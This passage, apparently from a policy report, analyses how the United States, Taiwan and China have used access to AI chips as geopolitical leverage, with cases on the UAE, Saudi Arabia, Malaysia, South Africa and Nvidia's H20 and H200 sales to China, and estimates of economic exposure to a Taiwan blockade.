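Most countries want chips so they can use AI, and they may be able to get AI elsewhere. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Great Game*, model two great powers that trade with each other while competing for influence over third countries. When the United States sells advanced chips to China, its chip companies profit. Chinese companies then use the chips to build AI products that they sell around the world. A third country that can get good AI from China has less reason to fear an American cutoff.

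In the model, each power restricts sales to the other when their products are close substitutes. They have less reason to do so when the products meet different needs, because both then have more to gain from trading. Countries that buy from both can benefit from the rivalry, because each power has a reason to make its offer attractive.

Chinese and American language models can do many of the same jobs, so by this reasoning the United States has a non-military motive to restrict chip sales. But even a free Chinese model needs chips to run, so Chinese models weaken American leverage over software more than over hardware.

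### How buyers defend themselves

In the model, governments set their policies before the supplier makes any threat. They can prepare by subsidizing a domestic alternative, limiting purchases from the dominant supplier, or finding a second foreign source. In the simplest version, which has only financial services, every country cuts itself off from the dominant supplier completely. Each country expects the supplier to take all the gains from trade, so the country loses nothing by leaving. Everyone ends up worse off than in a world without threats.

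Clayton and colleagues regard this as an extreme case. The first alternative reduces a supplier's leverage the most, so a country can protect itself by diversifying a few critical inputs and leaving the rest of its trade alone. They point to Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after the sanctions of 2014. They think this helps explain why the much broader financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

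Countries also learn from threats made against others. Fishman argues that the 2014 sanctions on Russia prompted China to start its own payment system the following year. The system now has about 1,700 participating institutions. China wants it mainly as insurance, ready to expand in a crisis, so it can be useful without replacing the dollar.

A chip industry is harder to build as insurance than a payment system, which can run at low volume for years and then expand. A chip factory with few customers loses money and gets little of the practice it needs to improve its yield, and most countries could not afford such a factory anyway. Buying chips from several companies is easier but offers little protection, because nearly all of those companies are American and rely on TSMC.

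A supplier can slow this kind of preparation by limiting its own demands. If buyers trust that the supplier will rarely use its power, they have less reason to pay for alternatives, and the supplier keeps more leverage for when it needs it. A cheap foreign product has a similar effect because it discourages competitors from starting up.

### What companies say they did

Successful threats are hard to study because the target gives way and the supplier never has to carry them out. In *Geoeconomic Pressure*, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence in analysts' reports and in earnings calls, where executives discuss results with investors. They used language models to search several hundred thousand of these reports and call transcripts for mentions of tariffs, sanctions and export controls. For each document that mentioned them, the models answered about 55 questions, including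 who applied the pressure and how the company responded. A change in investment counted only if the company itself attributed it to the policy.

Chinese technology companies reported that American controls had hurt them. They also reported buying some chips from Samsung and other Asian suppliers and investing more in domestic alternatives. SMIC told investors in February 2022 that it had quickly begun building new factories. Western companies mostly complied with the controls but tried to limit the cost. Nvidia said in November 2022 that it had largely offset its lost sales by selling other products to China.

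In the 2026 version of their study, presented in March, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues estimate that being targeted by export controls raised Chinese companies' probability of reporting higher research and development spending by about 33 percentage points, after adjusting for industry and date. For companies from other countries, the effect was about 3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study therefore supports the usual summary, that export controls cause their targets to do more research, only for Chinese companies.

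Chinese executives may have reasons to exaggerate, since Beijing wants companies to become self-reliant and investors like to hear that a company has a plan. The researchers checked their results against analysts' reports, but in the 2025 version those reports covered only 28 Chinese companies for 2024. Liu, Liu and colleagues also conclude that export controls may speed up innovation in the targeted economy, which makes the finding more credible. But more research does not guarantee more chips, and Huawei's output was still small in 2026.

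The earnings calls also suggest that Washington aims its restrictions where it has more leverage. American companies were more likely to report export controls or sanctions on China if they made products that the leverage formula ranks as harder for China to lose. Companies in the highest-ranked industries were nearly three times as likely to report them as companies in the median industry. But this analysis uses direct trade between the two countries, so it misses American control over chips made in Taiwan.

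### Threats that fail

A supplier that withholds chips loses sales, so a buyer may doubt its threat to do so. The threat is more believable if the supplier has carried out earlier threats against others, or if it would lose few sales by carrying out this one. AI chips were so scarce in 2026 that other customers would have bought most of what a supplier withheld. A proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, would give tax credits to companies that lose foreign sales, so that they have less reason to lobby for weaker export controls. The proposal acknowledges the objection that makers of advanced logic and memory chips are already producing at full capacity.

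The buyer must also believe that if it complies, the supplier will keep selling. The United States has changed its chip policy toward China several times, so Beijing has little reason to make concessions in return for a promise that the next change could cancel. Beijing's decision to keep Nvidia's H200 out of Chinese data centers fits the model's prediction that a government expecting future demands will limit its dependence in advance.

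Some threats fail because they would hurt the supplier too much. The model avoids this problem because its supplier punishes one small company at a time, which does the supplier almost no harm. Punishing a whole country can hurt the punisher much more. Canada sends more than three-quarters of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly sell them elsewhere. Yet when President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on Canadian goods, he soon exempted most of them. Fishman cites one estimate that the full tariff would have cost Americans about $700 per household.

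A threat can be credible and do little harm to the country making it, but still be too small to achieve its aim. To satisfy Washington, SMIC would have had to stop making advanced chips or cut its ties to the Chinese state convincingly enough to remove any security concern. Either would have hurt it more than losing foreign equipment, so the United States carried out the threat and SMIC started building. Governments make the same comparison. The prospect of losing 1% or 2% of national income might win a trade concession or a vote at the United Nations, but it is unlikely to make a government give up a territorial claim or a weapons program that it considers vital.

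In other cases, the supplier demands nothing. Fishman separates coercion, which aims to change a government's policy, from attrition, which aims to weaken a rival. He classes American chip controls on China under both Presidents Biden and Trump as attrition. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the goal was to keep "as large of a lead as possible." China could not end the controls by agreeing to some condition. Controls like these can greatly harm the target without giving the supplier any influence over its decisions.

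The two aims also call for opposite policies. Fishman argues that the United States should let China grow more dependent on American technology, and hold the threat of a cutoff in reserve, if it wants to deter China from invading Taiwan. It should cut off the technology now if it wants to make an invasion less likely to succeed. The Trump administration has been divided over this choice. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has pushed for tighter controls, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued for getting China "addicted" to American chips.

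## What supplier countries have obtained

Supplier countries have used access to chips as a threat or an inducement in at least five cases since 2023, with very different results. A change in behavior counts as influence only if the threat or offer caused it. Governments rarely publish such bargains, so most of the evidence comes from the order of events and officials' own explanations.

| Buyer country | What the supplier withheld or offered | What the supplier wanted | What followed |
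|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | US licenses for AI chips | An end to the AI company G42's Chinese ties | G42 dropped Chinese hardware and investments; chips came later |
| Saudi Arabia | US licenses for AI chips | Security safeguards, alongside investment in the United States | Saudi Arabia agreed and received a first allocation |
| Malaysia | Continued access without a US license | Tracking of chips that leave the country | Malaysia introduced permits; the United States later required licenses anyway |
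| South Africa | Taiwanese chips | Better treatment of Taiwan's representative office | South Africa asked for talks; Taiwan suspended the measure |
| China | Nvidia's H20 and H200 | A share of the revenue and continued reliance on American chips | Beijing discouraged or limited purchases |

### The UAE and G42

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. It used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. In 2023 the United States began requiring licenses for advanced AI chips bound for the UAE, and American officials pressed G42 over its links to China.

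G42 gave way in December 2023, when its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the US and China. Two months later, its investment fund said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement that the two companies negotiated with the US and UAE governments.

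Approval for the chips took longer. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The first license for G42 itself, in November 2025, covered up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and came with security and reporting requirements. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that this many GB300s would have half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei produced in China that year.

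In July 2026 the United States removed most of the remaining barriers to AI chip exports to the UAE. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, can now receive AI chips without a license. According to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata), the UAE is the first Arab country in group A:5, a category for trusted partners.

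G42's break with Chinese suppliers is the best evidence for the fifth premise. American officials made a specific demand, G42 met it at some cost, and its chief executive explained the decision as a choice between two sides. But G42 had other reasons to choose the American side. Nvidia's chips were better than Huawei's, Microsoft was offering money, and some members of Congress wanted the Commerce Department to consider sanctions on G42. The demand was also modest, since G42 changed its suppliers and sold some shares while the UAE kept its wider trade with China.

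It is harder to credit chips with securing the Emirati support that preceded the July 2026 easing. The Commerce Department's notice cites the UAE's "key role" in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. It also mentions decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presents the chips as a reward for military help. The UAE had opposed Iran long before it wanted AI chips, so it might well have helped without them.

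Another possible explanation, less flattering, is that an Emirati investment influenced the rule. The rule promises favorable review of license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency from a company linked to the Trump family to make a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. Nothing public shows that the investment affected the rule. If it did, the UAE was influencing the supplier country rather than being influenced by it.

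### Saudi Arabia and Malaysia

Saudi Arabia followed a similar path with less visible friction. In May 2024 the head of Alat, a state-owned electronics investor, told Bloomberg that the company would divest from China if the United States asked. A year later the kingdom launched Humain, a state-owned AI company that planned to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. Humain received its first large license on the same day as G42, for the same number of chips and with similar conditions.

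That license came during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, when he raised a promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The two governments also discussed fighter jets, a defense agreement and nuclear energy. Because these were all part of one package, nobody can say what Saudi Arabia gave in return for the chips. Alat's offer is more informative because it came before the package, but it was a promise about what the company would do if asked.

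Saudi Arabia still has less freedom to buy chips than the UAE. According to Morrison Foerster, the American rule of November 2026 restored the earlier license requirements for several groups of countries, including the one Saudi Arabia belongs to. The US government therefore still decides on each large Saudi purchase and can ask for something in return. It has given up most of that power over the UAE, although it could change the rule again.

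Malaysia was importing large numbers of chips for its data centers, and in March 2025 its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that the United States had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. In early July, Bloomberg reported that Washington was drafting a rule to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. On July 14, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, would need a permit and would have to give the authorities at least 30 days' notice.

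Within days of a threat to its chip supply, Malaysia did what the United States had asked, but it was also facing a tariff threat. A week before the announcement, President Trump had told Malaysia that its exports would face a 25% tariff from August, and the two governments were negotiating. The rate came down to 19%. Malaysia sells far more to the United States than it spends on AI chips, so the tariff may have been the stronger pressure. Malaysia also had its own interest in not becoming known as a smuggling route.

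The permits protected Malaysia only until November 2026, when it became one of the five countries whose AI chip imports generally need a US license. Washington could argue that the permit system had failed to stop smuggling. Other buyer countries, though, may conclude that meeting an American request does not secure continued access, which would make them harder to persuade the next time.

### Taiwan's two-day threat

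Taiwan made the clearest use of chips for a diplomatic purpose, but achieved very little. South Africa has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, but allowed it to run a liaison office in Pretoria. In 2024 South Africa told Taiwan to move the office to Johannesburg, and in 2025 it reclassified the office as purely commercial. China, South Africa's largest trading partner, wants other countries to have no official dealings with Taiwan.

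On September 23, 2025, Taiwan's trade authorities announced that 47 products, most of them chips or related goods, would need approval before export to South Africa. The measure was due to take effect after 60 days, but Taiwan suspended it two days after the announcement, saying that South Africa had asked for talks.

Taiwan obtained talks, but South Africa did not agree to restore the old status of Taiwan's office. Taiwan may have had its own reasons to stop restricting chip exports so soon. South Africa's foreign ministry pointed out that the country supplies metals that chipmakers need, such as palladium. Taiwan also depends on its reputation as a reliable supplier, and other customers could wonder whether a political quarrel might interrupt their own orders.

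The threat was also too weak for what Taiwan demanded, despite Taiwan's near-monopoly on manufacturing advanced chips. South Africa buys few of these chips, so it had little to lose in the short run, while reversing its decision would have offended China. A threat against a country with large AI data centers would be more serious, but Taiwan relies on most of those countries for its security.

### China and the H20

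The United States tried offering China access to chips. In July 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would license sales of the H20, which it had restricted in April. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China.

Chinese officials responded by summoning Nvidia at the end of July to explain alleged security risks in the H20, then pressing companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any hidden means of access. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, it sold about $50 million of H20s, a tiny fraction of what it had sold in China before April.

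The Council on Foreign Relations argued in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". It reasoned that China was so short of compute that even a weak American chip was worth having, and that refusing one made sense mainly as a way to get something better. The argument was plausible at the time because President Trump had just agreed to allow sales of the H200 to China, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

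### China and the H200

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing, case by case, applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The chips traveled from Taiwan through the United States so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff.

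The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) disclosed in November that Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that Washington had approved more than 879,000. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

Beijing let in far fewer Nvidia H200s than American licenses are thought to allow. In July it told leading AI companies that they could apply to buy limited quantities, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 by August, according to Moon's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026), citing the Financial Times. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case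 import licenses* (2026) reports that the American licenses are thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000, but that most of that allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

Two unnamed people told Reuters that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so American permission was no longer the obstacle to using these chips. If the number is right, Beijing was leaving idle about two-thirds as much compute as all of Huawei's AI chips will provide in 2026.

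The figure of 600,000 chips may be too high. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. The difference may be because suppliers still own much of the stock or because Nvidia recorded some of the sales in other quarters. If the smaller figure is right, Chinese companies received less than a tenth of what Washington had approved.

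Nvidia then ended the sales itself. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Kress had replaced Jensen Huang, who had negotiated the arrangement with President Trump and had resigned a week earlier.

If the 25% tariff applied to the full value of that quarter's sales, the US government collected about $600 million. It got no known political concession from Beijing and had not publicly asked for one in return for allowing H200 sales. The administration allowed the sales after trade negotiations in which China had leverage from its rare earth exports.

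### Why Beijing said no

Washington offered a much better chip, the H200, but Beijing still refused large imports after January, which does not fit the theory of a negotiating tactic very well. Beijing may have been holding out for the newer Blackwell chips, but a government that only wanted a better offer had little reason to turn down H200s while it waited.

Protection of Chinese chipmakers explains more of the policy. Officials said companies could buy H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference, which Huawei's best-selling chip is designed for. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The policy gives Huawei and its Chinese competitors a guaranteed market for what they can already make, and lets in just enough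 foreign chips to keep leading developers working.

Chinese companies pay more for chips because of this policy. By late October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Such prices suggest that the companies would have bought far more if their government had let them. The United States had leverage over Alibaba and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted their purchases because it judged a shortage less dangerous than dependence on American chips.

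### Ranking countries by access

The United States has also tried to replace case-by-case bargaining with general schemes. The most ambitious was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before it left office. It sorted the world into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy AI chips almost freely.
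- About 120 other countries faced limits. Each could import chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, in addition to small orders and special authorizations.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and a few others could not buy the chips.

The rule would have created bargaining power in the middle tier. A government there could double its national limit by signing a security agreement with the United States. A large American cloud company could get permission to build in those countries outside the limits, but could place no more than 7% of its AI compute in any one of them. The rule put India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, the UAE and Malaysia in this tier, which ranked several close partners below others.

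American chip companies and foreign governments protested. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Most of it remained in the regulations until November 2026, when a new rule formally removed it. According to Morrison Foerster, the repeal also ended a control on the parameters of the most advanced AI models but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

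The AI Diffusion Rule was never enforced, so it provides little evidence of what ranking countries can achieve. Washington has since bargained with countries individually, which lets it ask for what it most wants from each of them, such as investment from the Gulf states and customs checks from Malaysia. But buyers cannot see in advance what they must do to gain or keep access, which a published ranking would have shown them.

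The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, takes a more commercial approach. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data center equipment, models and applications for foreign customers, and the government supports the packages it selects with financing and diplomacy. The program is meant to make other countries less dependent on AI from American adversaries. A buyer signs a purchase contract, so any political benefit to the United States would come later, from the buyer's reliance on American suppliers. CNAS warned in May 2026 that the program depends on having enough chips to sell.

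In December 2025 the US State Department assembled Pax Silica, a group of countries, to coordinate AI supply chains from minerals to models. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, welcomed its founding declaration by saying that "the 21st century runs on compute and the minerals that feed it" (quoted in Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026, *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*). Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign. Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026.

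Members agreed to reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers, protect sensitive technology from countries of concern and look for joint projects. These are statements of intent with no penalties, and the declaration does not promise anyone chips. Membership apparently does not determine who gets them. The UAE signed in January 2026 and received license-free access in July, but the official reasons were the war, trade and investment. Singapore signed at the start, but in November the United States put it on the same list as Malaysia.

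### Selling or withholding

Washington remains divided over whether selling chips to China or withholding them would give it more power. Supporters of selling point out that chips are useless without software. Nearly all AI developers write for Nvidia's programming tools, and those who stay with Nvidia find it hard to switch. Sales also give Nvidia money for research and deprive Huawei of customers. If the United States refuses to sell, Chinese developers have to make Huawei's chips work, and eventually other countries will be able to buy a complete Chinese system. Huang said in April that "to concede that market is a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)).

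In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to advance a bill that would require licenses for chip sales to China (Roll Call, 2026). David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, opposed the bill and endorsed a post arguing that it would limit Trump's ability to position the United States against China.

Supporters of withholding chips from China argue that compute is the only part of AI in which the United States has a big lead. The Council on Foreign Relations considers China equal or better in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Supporters say selling chips to China would give away that lead for revenue American companies do not need, since other customers would buy everything they make. If the three million H200s in the council's scenario were split equally among China's four largest internet companies, each could build a data center about three times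 as large as any operating in December 2025.

CNAS also opposes sales to China, but wants the United States to export aggressively to allies and democratic partners. The two sides therefore disagree more about sales to China than about sales elsewhere. Someone can argue that Nvidia should sell to Malaysia or Brazil before Huawei does and still support a complete ban on sales to China.

**Nvidia's Chinese market.** Nvidia had 66% of China's AI chip market in 2024, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. In spring 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the share had fallen to zero and that American export policy had "largely backfired." The timing partly supports him. After two years of controls, Nvidia still had most of the market because it could sell weaker chips there. Its share collapsed after the United States suddenly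 restricted one of those chips, the H20, in April 2025, which showed Chinese buyers how quickly their supply could stop.

But Washington lifted that restriction within months, and sales did not recover, because Beijing would not allow the purchases. American sellers cannot keep a buyer dependent if its government is determined to avoid dependence. If Beijing aims to replace Nvidia as soon as it can, looser export rules would only have delayed the loss of the market.

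"Zero" was also premature. Besides the H200s, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, graphics cards weak enough to export legally. They together list for more than $35 billion, nearly three times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in 2026. The cards may not all be delivered, and Beijing told companies to stop buying a similar Nvidia card in 2025. But after four years of controls, Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia.

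Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Supporters of chip sales to China can reasonably say that some of this money would otherwise have gone to Nvidia. But Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, and the price of its main AI chip has risen by about 20%. While Huawei can sell every chip it makes, competition from Nvidia would reduce its prices more than its output. Huawei is also slow to turn extra revenue into extra chips, because each advanced chip takes about eight months to manufacture, compared with about three at TSMC.

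Software provides better evidence for the case for selling chips to China. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model so that engineers could adapt it to Ascend chips, and did not offer the same to Nvidia or AMD. More than four million developers reportedly use Huawei's programming tools, though many may do so only occasionally, and far more use Nvidia's. If Huawei's tools become good enough that developers choose to keep using them, the United States will lose leverage that it could not easily regain by reopening sales.

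**Huawei's exports.** There is little evidence so far that Huawei will supply the countries America refuses, since the company has shelved its worldwide launch. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later, and Huawei said it had sold none of these chips in Malaysia. In late 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations found no evidence of a large AI chip cluster outside China that a Chinese company both owned and operated.

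This record partly reflects American pressure. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate US export rules, which would discourage a foreign buyer even if Huawei had chips to spare. It also reflects a shortage of Huawei chips, so selling American chips to China could backfire. If Alibaba and Tencent could fill their data centers with H200s, they would need fewer chips from Huawei, and Huawei could send more abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly says that Chinese cloud companies with enough chips at home could start to build data centers in other countries.

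On this evidence, the case for withholding chips from China is stronger than the case for selling them for the next few years. Withholding keeps China short of chips, and sales have not led to any visible cooperation from Beijing. The case for selling depends on how it affects the growth of Chinese software and manufacturing. That effect is slower, and it is too early to judge it from the 2026 figures. Neither policy has given the United States much influence over the Chinese government.

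### What buyer countries want

Many buyer countries would prefer not to depend on either the United States or China. Yew and colleagues describe plans for "sovereign AI" in the European Union, Canada, Brazil, India and Africa. These plans range from domestic data centers to models in local languages. France has formed partnerships with the UAE and India as part of an effort to build a "third pole" alongside the two.

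Smaller countries have fewer options. Singapore and Rwanda wrote an AI playbook for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries, and presented it at the United Nations in September 2024. It advises small states to form coalitions that pool demand and talent. A group of small buyers could probably negotiate better prices and contract terms than any one of them alone. Resisting an export ban would be harder, because pooling demand does not create another source of chips. The UAE got its terms by offering things the United States wanted, including money, military cooperation and sites with plenty of electricity, and few small states can offer as much.

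Even a national AI system usually runs on foreign hardware. Yew and colleagues reproduce a map from a 2024 Nvidia investor presentation that shows the company's role in sovereign AI projects around the world. They argue that companies now sell sovereignty as a product, and that governments that buy it let the vendors define what it means.

Yew and colleagues compare these arrangements with the concessions that American and British oil companies held in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Those companies controlled production on other countries' land until the host governments took over the industry. The researchers acknowledge a major difference in that the oil was in the host country's ground, while AI companies bring the resource with them. A government that seized a foreign-run data center would have aging chips and no way to replace them.

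Local models may be a more achievable form of independence. Singapore's SEA-LION outperforms leading companies' models on Indonesian languages. South Korea increased its efforts to build its own models after GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islets, which South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed. A country can train models like these with far fewer chips than a leading general model needs, and can keep using them if relations with its supplier deteriorate.

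## The supplier's own dependence

The United States imports most of the AI chips it sells or withholds, along with much of the data center equipment used with them. If it cuts off a buyer country, that country may have something to withhold in return. A war could also interrupt American supplies, even if neither side targeted AI companies.

### What the United States imports for AI

AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025, according to *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The share in 2023 was 15% (Axios, *The AI boom's hidden cost*, 2026).

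US customs records sort imports into more than 18,000 products, each with a ten-digit code, but the codes rarely show what a product is for. Waugh had a language model compare each code with standard industry descriptions and rate its relevance to AI infrastructure as high, medium or low. The model rated 645 codes as high, including those for processors, memory and less obvious goods such as refined copper. Computing hardware makes up roughly half the value of these imports, and the rest includes electrical, networking and cooling equipment.

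The method counts everything that enters under a high-rated code, whoever buys it, so the 23% includes copper used in house wiring. The change over time is better evidence, because imports in the high and low groups followed almost identical trends until early 2024 and then diverged. From 2023 to 2025, AI-related imports grew by 73% and other imports by 3%. Waugh got similar results with reworded prompts and with a cruder method that used no language model.

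The dollar value is less certain. *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026), the bank's summary of the study, puts these imports at $379 billion in 2025. If they grew by 73% to reach that figure, the increase was about $160 billion. Yet Waugh estimates that, even after counting higher American exports, the US trade deficit would have been nearly $200 billion smaller without the AI boom.

Taiwan and Mexico each supply about a quarter of America's AI-related imports, while mainland China supplies less than a tenth. Mexico sells electrical, cooling and networking products, which other countries also make. It also buys many AI-related goods from the United States, and Waugh believes that some products cross the border several times during assembly, so an interruption in trade would hurt both countries. Taiwan is much harder to replace. In January 2026, it supplied 94% of American imports of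 graphics processors, the category that includes Nvidia's AI chips, according to Chmura, an economics consultancy.

American tariff policy has accommodated this dependence. Horwich reports that AI-related goods faced an effective tariff of 4.5% in 2025, compared with 12.1% for other goods, mostly because of an exemption for consumer electronics. Higher tariffs would have raised the cost of the data centers that Washington wants American companies to build.

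### If chips stopped leaving Taiwan

A blockade would stop finished chips from leaving Taiwan and keep out the fuel and materials its factories need. Bloomberg Economics expects manufacturers elsewhere to use up their chip inventories within weeks. Taiwanese factories that survived but stood idle might need months to resume exports after the blockade ended. In a war, missiles, power cuts or cyberattacks could close them for much longer, and engineers might be unwilling to come to work.

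If Taiwan stopped exporting chips, data centers would keep running on the chips they already have, but almost everyone would stop adding new ones at the same time. Countries' shares of world compute would therefore change slowly. In an ordinary export ban, the banned country's share falls because everyone else keeps adding chips.

On the rough estimates given earlier, the world would have about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and China would have 3.6 million of them. If Chinese companies then added 1.1 million in a year and nobody else added any, China's share would rise from 7% to 9%. A war would probably disrupt China's chipmakers too, which would make the increase smaller. The United States would keep its lead for years, but its hardware would be aging and it would have few spare parts.

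The interruption would also change what Washington could threaten. Refusing to supply new chips would put little pressure on a buyer country when nobody was receiving any. Access to data centers already running would become more valuable, so the power to close a cloud account would matter more.

### Estimates of the economic damage

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year. Its estimates of lost economic output are:

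| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| World | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| United States | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| China | 8.9% | 11% |
| Taiwan | 12.5% | 40% |

The calculation starts with factory capacity in 2024. Losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. (The figure of 90% in CNAS's brief covers only the most advanced chips.) Bloomberg Economics then assumes that industries that use chips cut their output roughly in proportion to the shortage, because manufacturers can't sell a car or phone with one chip missing. It also estimates the losses to those industries' suppliers, such as metal producers that sell to carmakers.

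In the war scenario, China also stops exporting chips, and ports across East Asia lose capacity. If an industry suffers both a chip shortage and lost trade, the model counts only the larger loss. A fall in financial markets adds to the total. The 40% figure for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars.

The researchers assume the war lasts a year, although they think a few months is plausible. Stockpiles could also reduce the damage. But the estimate leaves out a Chinese ban on critical minerals and may understate a crash in AI investment. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the loss would exceed 15% of world output. Bloomberg Economics considers both a war and a full blockade unlikely for now.

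### China's greater exposure

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Epoch AI used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to model the loss of Taiwan's chips and a break in trade between the two countries.

These tables reveal dependence that import figures miss. Suppose chips that a carmaker buys directly make up 2% of a car's value. Electronic modules make up another 20%, and chips account for 15% of the value of each module. The car's total chip content is then 2% + (20% × 15%) = 5%. A full analysis repeats this step for the suppliers' suppliers and so on. If the matrix A lists what each industry buys per dollar of its output, the total requirements are:

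I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹

*Hidden Exposure* (2023) used this approach and found that American manufacturers rely far more on China than standard measures suggest, because goods from third countries contain Chinese parts. Older tables combined chips with other electronics, but the OECD's *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* uses newer data that treat chips as a separate industry.

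Input-output tables usually assume that companies keep buying inputs in the same proportions, so they can't show how quickly a factory might redesign a product. They also measure inputs by price, though a shortage of a cheap chip can delay production of an expensive machine. Even tables that list chips as a separate industry group AI chips with washing machine chips.

The Bloomberg Economics blockade scenario gives a similar ratio. China's loss of 8.9% is 2.8 times the American loss of 3.2%. This only modestly confirms the ratio, since both estimates use input-output tables. In the war scenario the ratio falls to 1.7, partly because China would keep its own chips at home while the United States lost access to them.

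China is probably more exposed overall because manufacturing, especially of electronics, is a larger part of its economy. But American AI companies would lose far more new compute than their Chinese competitors, because the United States receives most of the world's new AI chips.

A smaller economic loss does not guarantee that a country can hold out longer. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise, a structured discussion of an imagined crisis, held at the think tank RAND to test American options. Executive branch officials, congressional representatives and people from industries that use chips worked through a Chinese attempt to unify with Taiwan. In the exercise, the United States never gained an advantage, whether unification was peaceful or contested. Helping Taiwan resist risked economic turbulence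 that the United States could not sustain politically for long.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the side better able to withstand the loss of Taiwan's chips would have the advantage. A government that controls the press and cares intensely about Taiwan might endure a 9% loss more easily than an elected government would endure a 3% loss. But a single exercise shows only how one group of players reasoned, and most of them had not known how interdependent the chip industry was. American officials have studied the problem much more since 2023.

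### Do chip factories protect Taiwan?

People who think Taiwan's chip industry protects the island often call it a "silicon shield." They argue that because China and the United States both need the factories, China won't attack them and the United States will defend them. Brookings' *How secure is Taiwan*, a podcast recorded in Taipei, also links the island's security closely to its chip industry.

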